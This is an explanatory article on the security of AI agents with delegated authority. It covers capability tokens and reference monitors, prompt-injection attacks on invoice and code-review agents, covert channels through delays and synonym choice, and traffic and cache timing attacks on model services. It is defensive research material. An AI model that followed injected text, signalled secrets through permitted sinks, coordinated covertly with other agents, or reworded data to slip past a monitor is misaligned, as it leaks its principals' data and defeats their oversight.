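# Side channels, denial of service and covert coordination by AI agents with limited authority

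## Delegated authority and what a permission check decides

An AI agent is a language model and the software that lets it act. The model receives a task in words and proposes a step, such as opening a file or sending a message. The software carries out the step through a tool, which is an interface to a mailbox, a database or a payment system, and returns the result as text that the model uses to propose its next step. These tools need credentials (passwords, keys or access tokens) that belong to a person or a company, so the agent works with authority delegated to it. Much of computer security is about keeping such authority narrow, but even an agent with very narrow authority can leak information through the timing of its requests, overload a service it is allowed to call, or contribute to a result that no one approved, all without exceeding its permissions.

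An agent's credentials are dangerous because the text a model reads can influence how it uses them. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) point out in *AGENTCAP* that credentials often stay valid for a whole session, while retrieved documents, web pages, messages and earlier tool results all influence what the model does next. Anyone who can write one of those texts can try to steer the agent, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The attacker does not need to pass an access check, because the agent already has.

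Suppose a company uses agents to reconcile its supplier invoices. An orchestrator, meaning an agent that splits a task and hands out the parts, divides the work between two other agents. The reader agent may read the company's private ledger and compare it with the invoices. The poster agent may publish short status notes on a page that suppliers can see. This page is a sink, meaning a destination to which an agent can send data. Both agents call the same metered provider, an outside firm that runs computations on request and charges by usage. Now suppose that, for convenience, the company gives all three agents one account with every permission. A supplier could add a line to an invoice asking for its competitors' balances, and if the model treated that line as an instruction, the account would permit both reading the balances and posting them.

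### The confused deputy

This problem is older than language models. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system found that the compiler had the licence and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

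Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct until the staff added the licence. The compiler then had authority from both the user and the licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. The rules for opening a file grew to include fourteen logical operators. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens by itself, without a key, for anyone deemed worthy.

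Hardy's solution was to give the compiler a direct capability to the statistics file, and to have the user supply a capability for the debugging output instead of a file name. A user with no access to the billing file would then have no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

An agent with session-long credentials has the same problem as the compiler, arguably in a worse form. The compiler's programmers knew which write served the user and which served Tymshare, but a language model receives its user's instructions and an attacker's text in the same stream and may confuse them. Capabilities remove only part of this problem, because the model can still choose the wrong capability from those it holds, or use the right one with an argument that an attacker supplied.

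### Capabilities and the reference monitor

A capability is an unforgeable token or reference that names a resource and permits stated operations on it. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to a particular object. The grant is the set of actions, resources, limits and expiry that a capability gives its holder. The tutorial recommends keeping grants small, a principle it calls least privilege, because a program that holds only what its job requires can do less damage through an accident or an error.

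Holders often need to pass authority on. Attenuation means deriving a new capability that is no wider than its parent, and a delegation chain is the sequence of capabilities from the first issuer to the agent that finally acts. Miller and colleagues use a construction from 1974 to show that a holder can revoke access after passing it to another program, which many researchers believed was impossible. Alice, who has access to Carol, gives Bob a forwarder that relays his messages to Carol, and she keeps the switch that turns the forwarder off. If Bob has passed the forwarder to Ted, the switch cuts off Ted as well.

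Some component also has to compare each request with the grant. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, described such a trusted component, called a reference monitor. It had to be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson rejected a Honeywell operating system of the time as too large, since it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. For an AI agent, the monitor has to sit outside the model, because the model is the part that an attacker can persuade. The permission check is the monitor's decision about whether a proposed action falls within the grant.

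### AgentCap's token and gateway

AgentCap, a system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, applies these ideas to agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. A wrapper intercepts every call the model proposes and submits it to a policy engine. If the engine approves the call, it issues a short-lived token for that request, and a separate gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

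The policy engine issues a token only when seven conditions are met. The tool must be in its catalogue, the agent must not be in a sandbox, and the agent's trust score, a running record of its conduct, must be high enough. The purpose that the model declares must be on a list of permitted purposes. The agent must already hold valid tokens for any prerequisite step, and the new token must not complete a forbidden combination of capabilities. Sensitive arguments must also have acceptable provenance. For instance, a payment's recipient must have some support in the user's task or another trusted field, and the engine refuses a recipient that appears only in an outside document. The declared purpose is fairly weak evidence because the model supplies it. It serves mainly to stop the agent from using a token issued for one purpose for a different one.

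The token itself has thirteen fields. The right-hand column below gives invented values for a token that lets the orchestrator read the ledger.

| Symbol | Field | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| *j* | token identifier | a unique number |
| *u* | agent | orchestrator |
| *a* | action | read |
| *r* | resource | supplier ledger |
| *i* | declared intent | reconcile invoices |
| *s* | session | this morning's run |
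| *θ* | trust score at issuance | 0.8 |
| *q* | time of issuance | 10:00 |
| *e* | expiry | 10:05 |
| *b* | initial call budget | 20 calls |
| *P* | prerequisites | none |
| *G* | groups for forbidden combinations | financial data |
| *ρ* | reference to the audit record | a log entry |

Real grants can be more restrictive than this one. In the banking policy that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao print, the capability to send money lasts thirty seconds and covers one call.

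The policy engine digitally signs these fields, so the gateway can confirm that they are genuine without contacting the engine. The signature cannot show what has happened since, so the gateway also checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, that some of its budget remains, and that the agent presenting it, the requested action and the resource all match those in the token. A stolen copy is of little use to another agent, which would fail the identity check.

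### What the delegation rule guarantees

When the orchestrator delegates its access to the reader agent, it signs a child token, which records who delegated to whom, the parent token, and how many further times the holder may delegate (the remaining depth, *d*). Writing the child's fields with a prime, AgentCap accepts the child only if

*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e* and *d′* < *d*.

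A child token has the same action and resource as its parent, a budget no larger, an expiry no later, and a strictly smaller remaining depth. From the token above, the orchestrator could give the reader agent ten calls until 10:03, but not twenty-five calls, access until 10:10, or the right to change the ledger. Because the resource must be the same, the orchestrator also cannot limit the reader agent to one supplier's entries unless the policy's author has defined those entries as a separate resource and the orchestrator holds a token for it.

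When an agent uses its token, the gateway follows the chain from that token back to the first. At each hop it verifies the signature, compares the token with a snapshot of its parent's limits, and checks whether the token has been revoked. It then verifies the first token against the policy engine's key. The gateway repeats these checks at every use, so revoking one token also disables every token below it in the chain.

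If the gateway enforces the rule correctly, the guarantee follows by induction. Each step preserves the action and resource and never raises the budget or extends the expiry, so the last token in a chain of any length permits the same action on the same resource as the first, with no more calls and no later expiry. The remaining depth is a whole number that falls at every hop, so a token with remaining depth *d* can have at most *d* generations of descendants. The rule compares one child with one parent and does not add up the budgets of several children.

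The guarantee also assumes, as Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao state, that nobody can forge a signature or reach a tool by another route, and that the policy is right about which actions a task needs and which sources deserve trust. Under these assumptions, a call reaches a tool only if it satisfies the policy. This guarantee applies to access, one call at a time, and does not cover what the reader agent does with a ledger entry after reading it or how the agent's calls look to an observer.

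The evidence that AgentCap works within those limits is encouraging. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attacked instances of tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 33.23% of the time without AgentCap and never with it. For the older GPT-4o, the rate fell from 45.63% to 5.09%. AgentCap also reduced the share of tasks completed when no attack was under way, by 7.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Each figure comes from a single run, and AgentCap's developers also wrote the policies, although they froze them before the test. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o targeted what the model writes to its user, which a monitor at the tool boundary cannot intercept. The others exploited arguments that the policy left unprotected or fields that it left unlabelled. In a much smaller test of delegation, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts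 to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. Even if permission checks prevent all unauthorised access, the program may still pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson observed that such a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a faulty computation, which leaves wrong results as evidence. He called preventing these leaks the confinement problem.

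Some of the leaks on his list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file in the owner's directory or sending the owner a message. Others use actions that no one would think to forbid. For example, a program can encode information in the bill for its services, which its owner must see. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

In a subtler case, the confined program needs only permission to read files that the owner can write. Many systems lock a file against writing while another program is reading it. The confined program opens a file to signal a one and leaves it closed to signal a zero. The owner's program tries to open the same file for writing and learns the bit from whether the attempt fails. Two more files serve as clocks, one for "bit ready" and the other for "bit received", so the programs can exchange a stream of bits using only permitted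 attempts to open files.

The last item on the list is system load. A program that alternates between heavy and light computing changes the speed of the whole machine, and any other program running at the same time can measure the change. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson noted that a suitable code will carry a message over it reliably as long as the effect on performance is not zero.

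Total isolation, under which the confined program may call no other program, would prevent all this, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. He proposed instead that the customer decide in advance what goes into the bill and the system load, and that the operating system slow the program down or generate spurious disk activity to match. He expected this to take a lot of computing resources. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, he suggested a less demanding option, limiting the channel's capacity, which is the highest rate, in bits per use or per second, at which it can carry information reliably.

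### Side channels and covert channels

Lampson kept the word "covert" for channels that nobody intended for information, such as system load, and counted the file locks as storage. Current usage is wider. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a *covert channel* as one through which two cooperating entities transfer information against the security policy without exceeding their access authorisations. A permission check does not catch the transfer because both entities stay within those authorisations. The file locks fit NIST's *covert storage channel*, in which one party directly or indirectly writes to a location that the other later reads. System load fits its *covert timing channel*, in which the sender varies its own use of a resource and the receiver observes the effect on response time.

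A side channel is information that a system reveals unintentionally through time, size, cost or errors. It needs no cooperating sender. NIST's *side channel* entry is narrower, covering an attacker who infers a secret from such things as a program's execution time, memory use or power consumption.

The same traffic can be a side channel or a covert channel, depending on whether someone arranged it to send information. If the reader agent takes longer over suppliers with many disputed invoices, anyone who can time its calls to the metered provider learns something about the ledger through a side channel. If hidden text in an invoice induces the agent to pause for a long time to signal a one and a short time to signal a zero, the result is a covert channel, even if the agent follows the text with no wish to deceive.

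### Confidentiality, availability and joint misuse

Saltzer and Schroeder sort security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. They add that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, as is usually the case with an agent that holds a valid token. Capabilities deal most directly with modification, because the reader agent cannot alter the ledger without a write capability. Release and denial of use are harder to contain.

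Side and covert channels cause a loss of confidentiality, but an agent can also cause a loss of availability, which requires no secret. The reader agent could send the metered provider enough permitted calls, or demanding enough ones, to make the service unusably slow for its other customers, which is denial of service. It could also leave the service running and drive up the company's bill, which is denial of wallet. The same provider can contribute to a loss of confidentiality because both agents call it, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every mechanism users share is a potential path for information between them.

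Joint misuse arises differently from these, but it may cause either kind of loss. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend splitting a sensitive power between two keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise the protected information. This protection weakens if the two keyholders act together. Covert coordination is joint action by agents that their principals (the people or organisations they act for) have not approved and cannot readily see. Two agents can also produce a forbidden result because the same injected text has reached both. In AgentCap, a message between agents confers no authority, so the reader agent cannot give the poster agent its access to the ledger by writing to it. But it can send the poster agent a figure from the ledger. Unless the policy protects the wording of status notes, the poster agent's own token then allows it to publish that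 figure.

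## Why a permission check misses content, quantity and timing

The poster agent can publish a ledger figure if the gateway checks only which agent is posting, whether its token is valid and which page it is posting to. A harmless status note from the same agent to the same page would give identical results on all three checks, so the gateway has to treat the two notes alike. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this and tests it on simulated office work.

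### The check as a function

DelegateGuard is a reference monitor for agents that hand subtasks to other agents. Its capabilities resemble AgentCap's, but they describe data as well as tools. Each grant lists its holder, purpose, data labels, operations, sinks, remaining delegation depth, and whether it has been revoked. A label is a tag, such as "confidential contract clause", that travels with a piece of data. Grants have no call budget, and the prototype leaves out expiry times.

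When an agent proposes an action, the monitor looks at the agent (*h*), the purpose (*p*), the operation (*o*), the labels on the data that would move (*L*) and the sink (*s*). It allows the action under a capability *c* only if

*h* = holder(*c*), *p* is within purpose(*c*), *o* ∈ operations(*c*), *L* ⊆ labels(*c*), *s* ∈ sinks(*c*), and every capability in the delegation chain of *c* is still active.

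The symbol ∈ means "is a member of" and ⊆ means "is contained in". Tran-Truong and colleagues call the last condition an active lineage. Any failed condition leads to refusal. Since these are simple comparisons, a decision takes only one or two microseconds.

Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting to a worker agent. The contract contains a planted instruction for the model to send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address. The worker's capability lists the user as its only sink, so the monitor blocks the request. Attenuation, which here also covers purposes, labels and sinks, prevents the worker from creating a helper with wider access.

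Models do need this kind of control. Two small, freely available models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 attacked cases, and DelegateGuard blocked all of these actions. But every attack involved an action outside the grant or relied on a revoked grant, so any correct monitor would have blocked them. An attack that involves only actions the grant allows is harder to block.

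### A proof about permitted sinks

The payload of an action is the data it carries, such as the text of a comment. Proposition 1 in *DelegateGuard* covers any monitor that bases its decision on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and delegation chain, regardless of the payload's content or volume. The proposition states that for every authorised sink that outsiders can read, there is an execution that delivers arbitrary secret content through that sink with the monitor's permission.

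Suppose an active delegation chain authorises agent *h* to perform operation *o* on data labelled *L* for purpose *p* at a sink *s* that outsiders can read. By assumption, the monitor allows this action with a harmless payload. If the payload is secret instead, but *h*, *p*, *o*, *L* and *s* are unchanged, the monitor receives the same inputs and so allows the action again. Anyone who reads the sink then learns the secret. The inputs don't include volume either, so the agent can post a whole document as easily as a sentence.

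The proposition holds for arbitrary secrets only if an agent can remove or misstate a label, because the secret payload must be sent under the same *L* as the harmless one. If labels are always accurate, a secret whose label lies outside the grant changes *L*, and the monitor blocks it. The proposition then covers only secrets that the grant allows the agent to send to that sink.

Both situations are realistic. A code-review agent may need to read an embargoed vulnerability report and comment on it in a public repository, so its grant includes both the report's label and the public sink. Accurate labels would not stop this agent from publishing the report's contents. They would stop the poster agent from publishing a balance, because it has no need for the ledger's label. But labels are hard to keep accurate once text has passed through a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*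 (2026) notes that a model processes its context as a stream of tokens (words or fragments of words) that may combine information from several sources. It is then unclear which labels a sentence written by the model should carry.

In DelegateGuard's design, the software that connects an agent to a mailbox or repository assigns the labels, and agents cannot drop them. The test of the proposition used a weaker arrangement, in which agents declared their own labels.

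### The adaptive test

Tran-Truong and colleagues built 26 attacks on five workflows: email triage, calendar scheduling, contract summaries, code review and customer records. Two of the six attack families requested authority that the grant lacked. The other four stayed within the grant. They manipulated the wording of the purpose, declared that secret data had no label, passed data through memory shared with a second agent, or posted the secret to a permitted sink that outsiders could read. An attack counted as a leak if the secret reached a place the attacker could see. The team also tested each defence on five legitimate tasks.

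| Defence | What it checks | Leaks (of 26 attacks) | Legitimate tasks blocked (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 18 | 0 |
| Static allowlist | whether the sink is on the workflow's list | 3 | 0 |
| Label tracking | whether data with this label may reach this sink | 3 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | the function above | 3 | 0 |
| Output monitor | whether the payload contains the secret | 0 | 4 |

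DelegateGuard's three leaks all came from code review, the only one of the five workflows whose legitimate sink was public. The output monitor stopped them because it alone inspected the payload. But it did not check where the payload was going, so it also blocked four tasks in which the agent was right to send confidential content to the user or an internal record.

The output monitor's zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The monitor searched for a known marker inside the secret, and as Tran-Truong and colleagues describe the six families, none involved rewording or encoding the secret to get past the monitor. An attacker who asked the agent to describe the vulnerability in different words might well have succeeded.

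The figure of three leaks in 26 is not an estimate of the rate in real deployments either, because it depends on how many of the workflows have a public sink. A wider set of 93 attacks on the same workflows produced nine leaks with DelegateGuard and twelve with the allowlist. On three further workflows whose legitimate sinks outsiders could read, DelegateGuard leaked in 36 of 84 attacks, or 43%. When the experimenters instead treated every legitimate sink as internal, its leaks fell to zero. That drop is partly true by definition, since a secret sent to an internal sink does not count as a leak. Still, the proposition predicts this pattern, and the practical implication is that a company should look for leaks at the sinks outsiders can read.

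A longer test had a similar result. Agents running on Qwen2.5-7B exchanged free-form messages and could try again after a refusal. DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked runs to nine, all in code review, and the agents completed all 45 legitimate runs.

DelegateGuard and the allowlist score the same in the table, but capabilities also help with revocation and with data that the agent should not be moving. In five further attacks, a worker tried to send its data after the user had cancelled the task, and in another five it tried to send data with an ungranted label to a permitted sink. The allowlist permitted all ten, while DelegateGuard refused them. But this advantage depends on careful grants. When the experimenters added one external web address to the grants for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, and the monitor stopped only those that relied on revoked authority.

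Tran-Truong and colleagues conclude that capabilities need to be paired with a check on content at public sinks, and they leave building the combination to future work. Their figures suggest that it would do well on this test. An output monitor applied only to the public review comments would have stopped the three remaining leaks. It would also have avoided the monitor's four wrongful blocks, because those tasks all sent their data elsewhere.

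### Variables that the check never reads

Proposition 1 is about content and volume, but its proof does not rely on anything specific to either. The following extension to other variables is derived from that proof, but Tran-Truong and colleagues do not state it.

1. Divide the facts about a proposed action into those that the check reads, *x*, and all the others, *y*. For DelegateGuard, *x* consists of the holder, purpose, operation, labels, sink and state of the delegation chain. The rest, *y*, includes the wording of the payload, the delay since the last action, the computing consumed so far, and what other agents have done.
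2. The decision is a function of *x* alone, so it is the same for (*x*, *y*) and (*x*, *y′*), whatever *y* and *y′* are.
3. If the check allows a legitimate action (*x*, *y*), it therefore also allows (*x*, *y′*).
4. If (*x*, *y′*) is harmful, the check can prevent the harm only by refusing the legitimate action as well.

Delay is the simplest case. The check returns the same result whether the reader agent makes a permitted call immediately or after a pause, so it cannot stop the pauses from revealing something about the ledger. For information to leak, something must also make the delay depend on the secret, and an observer must be able to measure the delay. How much can leak depends on how precise the measurement is and how much other delays vary.

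A permission check that doesn't count calls applies the same rule to the thousandth call as to the first, even if a thousand calls together overload the provider.

A permission check can also miss a combination of actions by different agents. For example, the reader agent might ask to read a balance while the poster agent asks to publish a note. If the check evaluates each request separately, it may allow both, even if the company would forbid the combination.

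Some checks use only part of the information in a variable. AgentCap's gateway compares the time with a token's expiry, but it treats calls at 10:01 and 10:02 alike because both fall within the ledger token's five-minute life. A budget of 20 calls blocks the twenty-first, but it does not distinguish 20 calls that use few resources from 20 that use many. In each case *x* contains only the answer to a yes-or-no question, so the agent can vary anything that does not change the answer.

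The derivation shows what a check cannot prevent, but does not estimate the damage. A variable the check does not read may be harmless because the agent cannot influence it, no one outside can observe it, or its effects are too small to matter.

### Open leaks and side channels

A secret posted in a public review comment leaks through the comment's text, not through a side channel, because comments exist to carry text. Lampson called such paths, including the bill on his list, legitimate channels. The time the agent took to write the comment, however, could be a side channel.

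Both leaks pass the permission check because it takes neither the text nor the delay as input, but they need different remedies. A monitor that reads the comment may catch the secret in it but does nothing about the delay. Releasing every comment at a fixed hour would hide the delay, but the secret in the text would still be published.

The boundary is less clear when an agent encodes information in a choice between harmless phrasings. Suppose the poster agent writes "reconciliation complete" if a competitor's balance is overdue and "reconciliation finished" if it is not. The note contains nothing confidential, so a monitor that searches for balances will pass it. The system's designers did not intend the choice of synonym to carry information, so it is a covert channel inside a permitted sink.

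### Monitors that keep a history

The derivation applies to the function that a designer has chosen and is not an objection to capabilities themselves. Its conclusion no longer holds for a variable once the monitor reads that variable. To read counts, sequences and the actions of other agents, the monitor mainly needs memory.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out what such monitors can achieve in principle. It considers any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Its example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state called "no file read", in which sending is allowed. When the program opens a file, the monitor moves to the state "file read", in which sending is forbidden. The monitor can therefore allow one request and refuse a later, identical one.

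If this rule applied to both invoice agents at once, it would stop the poster agent from publishing a balance that the reader agent had passed to it. It would also stop every legitimate note written after the reader agent opened the ledger, and those notes make up most of the job. The monitor would have to recognise every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the program.

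Several recent designs for agents keep a history of this kind. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a capability monitor whose state is the set of tools an agent may still use. Reading from an untrusted source removes certain tools from that set. The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) works out the state a tool call would lead to and blocks the call if that state breaks the policy. If the state included a running total of spending, such a monitor could refuse a call that would take the total over a limit.

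*Tether* (2026) describes a more selective rule, which forbids an agent to upload a file copied from a sensitive list of servers unless the agent has rewritten the file since. The rule works when the agent uses separate tools to write and copy files. For an agent that uses a general command line, where each event is a string of text, *Tether* offers only an approximation.

A monitor that keeps a record of every call can still approve a harmful sentence. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) divides policies into those that concern only the current call, those that refer to earlier data (such as where a payee's name came from), those that limit how long ago an enabling event may have happened, and those that depend on the meaning of free text. Its monitors can check history and elapsed time, but its method does not cover judgments of meaning.

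Timing poses a different problem because a monitor can observe time but cannot stop it. Schneider discusses a rule that no user may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can detect that the limit is about to pass, but the time will still run out if it stops the program. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, stopping the program does enforce it. Similarly, a monitor can hold an agent's early call until a fixed moment, but it cannot send a late call before the agent has made it.

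*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) cites an earlier result that monitors able to suppress and insert actions can enforce strictly more policies than monitors that can only stop a program. For instance, a monitor could insert a dummy call whenever the agent is late, much as Lampson's operating system would generate spurious disk activity. A metered provider would charge for the dummy calls.

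### Noninterference

There is a stronger property that would exclude both the public comment and the telltale delay. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it and called it noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To state this exactly, let *w* be any sequence of commands issued by all the users, and let *P*(*w*) be the same sequence with the commands of group *G* deleted. Group *G* does not interfere with group *G′* if

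output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after *P*(*w*)

for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G′*. Goguen and Meseguer formulated the property for systems with a changing table of permissions, in which users can pass abilities to one another. They saw a correct table as only part of security, and wanted a separate proof that information does not flow where it should not.

A version for programs with secret inputs is easier to apply to agents. In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) compare two runs of a program that have the same public inputs but different secrets. The program is secure if an observer can never tell such runs apart. In the invoice example, the agents would run on two ledgers that differ only in one supplier's balance, and the other suppliers should see the same notes both times.

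Whether this rules out side channels depends on what counts as an output. Goguen and Meseguer included only what the system sends to its users, and acknowledged that users might learn things in other ways. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a timing-sensitive version, in which the two runs must also take the same number of steps. Even this version can miss differences in running time. Two branches of a program may execute the same number of instructions, but one may run faster because its data is already in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. Overload is a separate matter, because an agent that floods a provider in the same way whatever the ledger contains reveals nothing about the ledger.

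A monitor that watches a single run cannot test directly for noninterference, which *Hypercontracts* (2021) classifies as a property that takes at least two runs to refute. If the poster agent publishes "dispute open", the monitor cannot determine whether the agent would have published the same words with a different ledger. The agent can also reveal information by not posting. If it posts notes only about suppliers in dispute, the absence of a note reveals that there is no dispute, and the monitor has no action to examine.

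Schneider concludes that a monitor of this kind can prevent information flow only by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the rule against sending after reading, which also forbids some harmless runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) nevertheless proves full noninterference for every agent program that can be written in its small programming language. It tracks secrets that influence which step the program takes next, as well as those that flow into its data. FIDES, an earlier label-tracking system for agents, does not track the influence on the program's steps.

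Useful agents rarely satisfy noninterference, mainly because their job is to release something that depends on a secret. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a password checker, which violates noninterference when it works properly because its answer has to depend on the stored password. Likewise, a supplier who reads "dispute open" learns something about the ledger, as the company intends. An agent could satisfy noninterference by publishing the same notes whatever the ledger contained, but the supplier could not learn from them whether a dispute was open.

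A second reason is that cautious labelling can prevent useful work. If every output inherits the labels of everything that might have influenced it, labels accumulate until the system treats almost all of its results as secret, an effect known as label creep. An agent that has read one confidential document may then be unable to send anything to anyone. *APPA* (2026) identifies this as one reason strict tracking leaves agents stranded, and proposes recovery steps that let an agent continue when its labels would otherwise block it. In 1,320 guarded episodes, no attack succeeded, and utility ranged from 64.2% to 91%. This is much better than an agent that can do nothing, but it suggests that the protection can still leave a substantial amount of work unfinished.

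Designers can aim for a weaker policy, such as the channel control Goguen and Meseguer described, under which two groups may affect each other only through a named channel. The ledger could then affect what suppliers see, but only through the status notes. That would exclude the telltale delay, if delay counts as an output, but would not limit what the notes contain. To limit the notes as well, the company needs declassification, a deliberate and trusted decision to release particular information. It might restrict each note to "paid", "pending", "disputed" or "rejected".

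An attacker could exploit declassification by planting text that influences which word the agent chooses, so that the notes encode a competitor's balance. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a standard for this case, robust declassification, under which an attacker who can affect the system's behaviour should learn no more than one who can only watch. A fixed program that chose each word from the supplier's own ledger entries, without consulting the model, would come much closer to this standard than the poster agent does. But if the agent still decided when to publish each note, the timing could reveal the competitor's balance.

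## Timing and message size as information channels

How much the timing of a supplier note reveals depends on who is watching and whether the agent is helping them. Side channels need no help from the agent, and researchers have measured them on many commercial services. In a covert channel, injected text steers the agent to signal through its delays and message sizes. There is much less evidence about covert channels, but simple arithmetic gives limits on how much information they can carry.

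### Encrypted responses

An agent usually reaches its model over the internet, through a connection encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS). Encryption hides the text of each message but not when it was sent, and it usually adds only a small constant to the message's size. Many services stream their responses, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Anyone on the network path, such as an internet provider or the operator of a shared wireless network, can therefore record a long series of message sizes and delays without breaking the encryption.

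In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues showed that these sizes reveal the length of each token. Millions of sentences can fit the same series of lengths, so the team trained a language model on the target assistant's writing style to guess the most likely ones. It accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company computers, gives slightly lower figures for the same attack, 27% and 53%.

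Hiding token lengths does not hide the delays between tokens. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), Carlini and Nasr exploited techniques that speed up the easy parts of a response. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one. If the large model rejects a token, it has to go back to that point, so predictable text arrives faster than surprising text.

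Carlini and Nasr ran five such techniques on their own server, sent each of two prompts 100 times, and trained a simple classifier on the delays. It could tell the two prompts apart almost every time. On open-source systems they could also identify the topic of a conversation with more than 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude they could only distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language. An attacker who also controlled part of the prompt could recover phone or credit card numbers from the open-source systems. An attacker is unlikely to have that control in a chat service, but an agent that puts supplier invoices into its prompts gives outsiders some of it.

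McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, combined message sizes and delays in a test of 28 commercial models. They took 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money laundering conversations from the traffic alone, and tested them on wordings left out of the training. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, averaged over settings from very cautious to very inclusive. The score was above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, when guessing would give about half. Scores were lower for Google's and Amazon's models, between 71% and 84%.

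A watcher on a real network would see far more unrelated conversations than this, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% if the watcher accepted catching only 5% to 20% of the target conversations.

They advise reading these projections conservatively, and the numbers support that advice. At that ratio, a single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations would reduce precision to 10.5% for a classifier that caught half of its targets. Several models have exactly this precision at that setting. The 100% results therefore appear to reflect zero false alarms in a test of roughly that size, which is too small to show that false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000.

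Providers have responded unevenly. After the 2024 token-length attack, Cloudflare, a network company that also serves models, began adding text of random length to each streamed token. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft adopted similar padding. Mistral and xAI had deployed fixes by November 2025, while some providers declined to act or did not reply. All the published scores predate these fixes.

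### Traffic from agents

An agent's traffic has more structure than a chat's because each tool leaves its own pattern. A web search produces one burst for the retrieval and another for the summary, while image generation produces a long pause and then a large transfer. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on such patterns. It distinguished five types of agent behaviour with 94.1% accuracy and identified which of 50 agents a person was using with 86.7% accuracy. The scores fell only slightly when the traffic could also come from agents outside the training set.

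In the invoice example, an observer might learn that the company runs a reconciliation agent and when it runs, but not what any supplier is owed. Such facts can reveal more when combined. Zhang and colleagues used the set of agents a person relies on to guess that person's occupation from twelve broad categories. For simulated users in occupations with high exposure to language models, the right category was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Across all occupations, the figure was 58.9%. A check based on the usage preferences of 49 real people gave 69.1%, which favors the attacker, though the sample is small.

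More recent work suggests that encrypted traffic can also identify the model. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) computes 176 statistics from the encrypted traffic of ten downloadable models and finds that the same recording can reveal both the model and the category of the prompt. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites 97.7% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the models) for identifying the model in a large benchmark of this kind. The 2026 benchmark holds the prompt fixed when it identifies models and the model fixed when it identifies prompts. A real observer would often know neither, so these conditions favour the attacker.

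### Shared prompt caches

Another customer of the same provider can learn from timing without seeing any of the company's traffic. A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first token. Many providers keep the intermediate results in a cache and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same words, so the response starts sooner. If customers share the cache, one of them can send a guess at how another prompt began and learn from a fast response that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

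In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent random prompts of 5,000 tokens, and a second account sent prompts whose first 95% was identical. They compared 250 response times for the second account's prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference as evidence of caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared cached prompts between unrelated customers. A single response time indicated fairly well whether a prompt was cached, with an average precision of about 0.8 for most services. The largest tests of chat models cost under nine dollars each.

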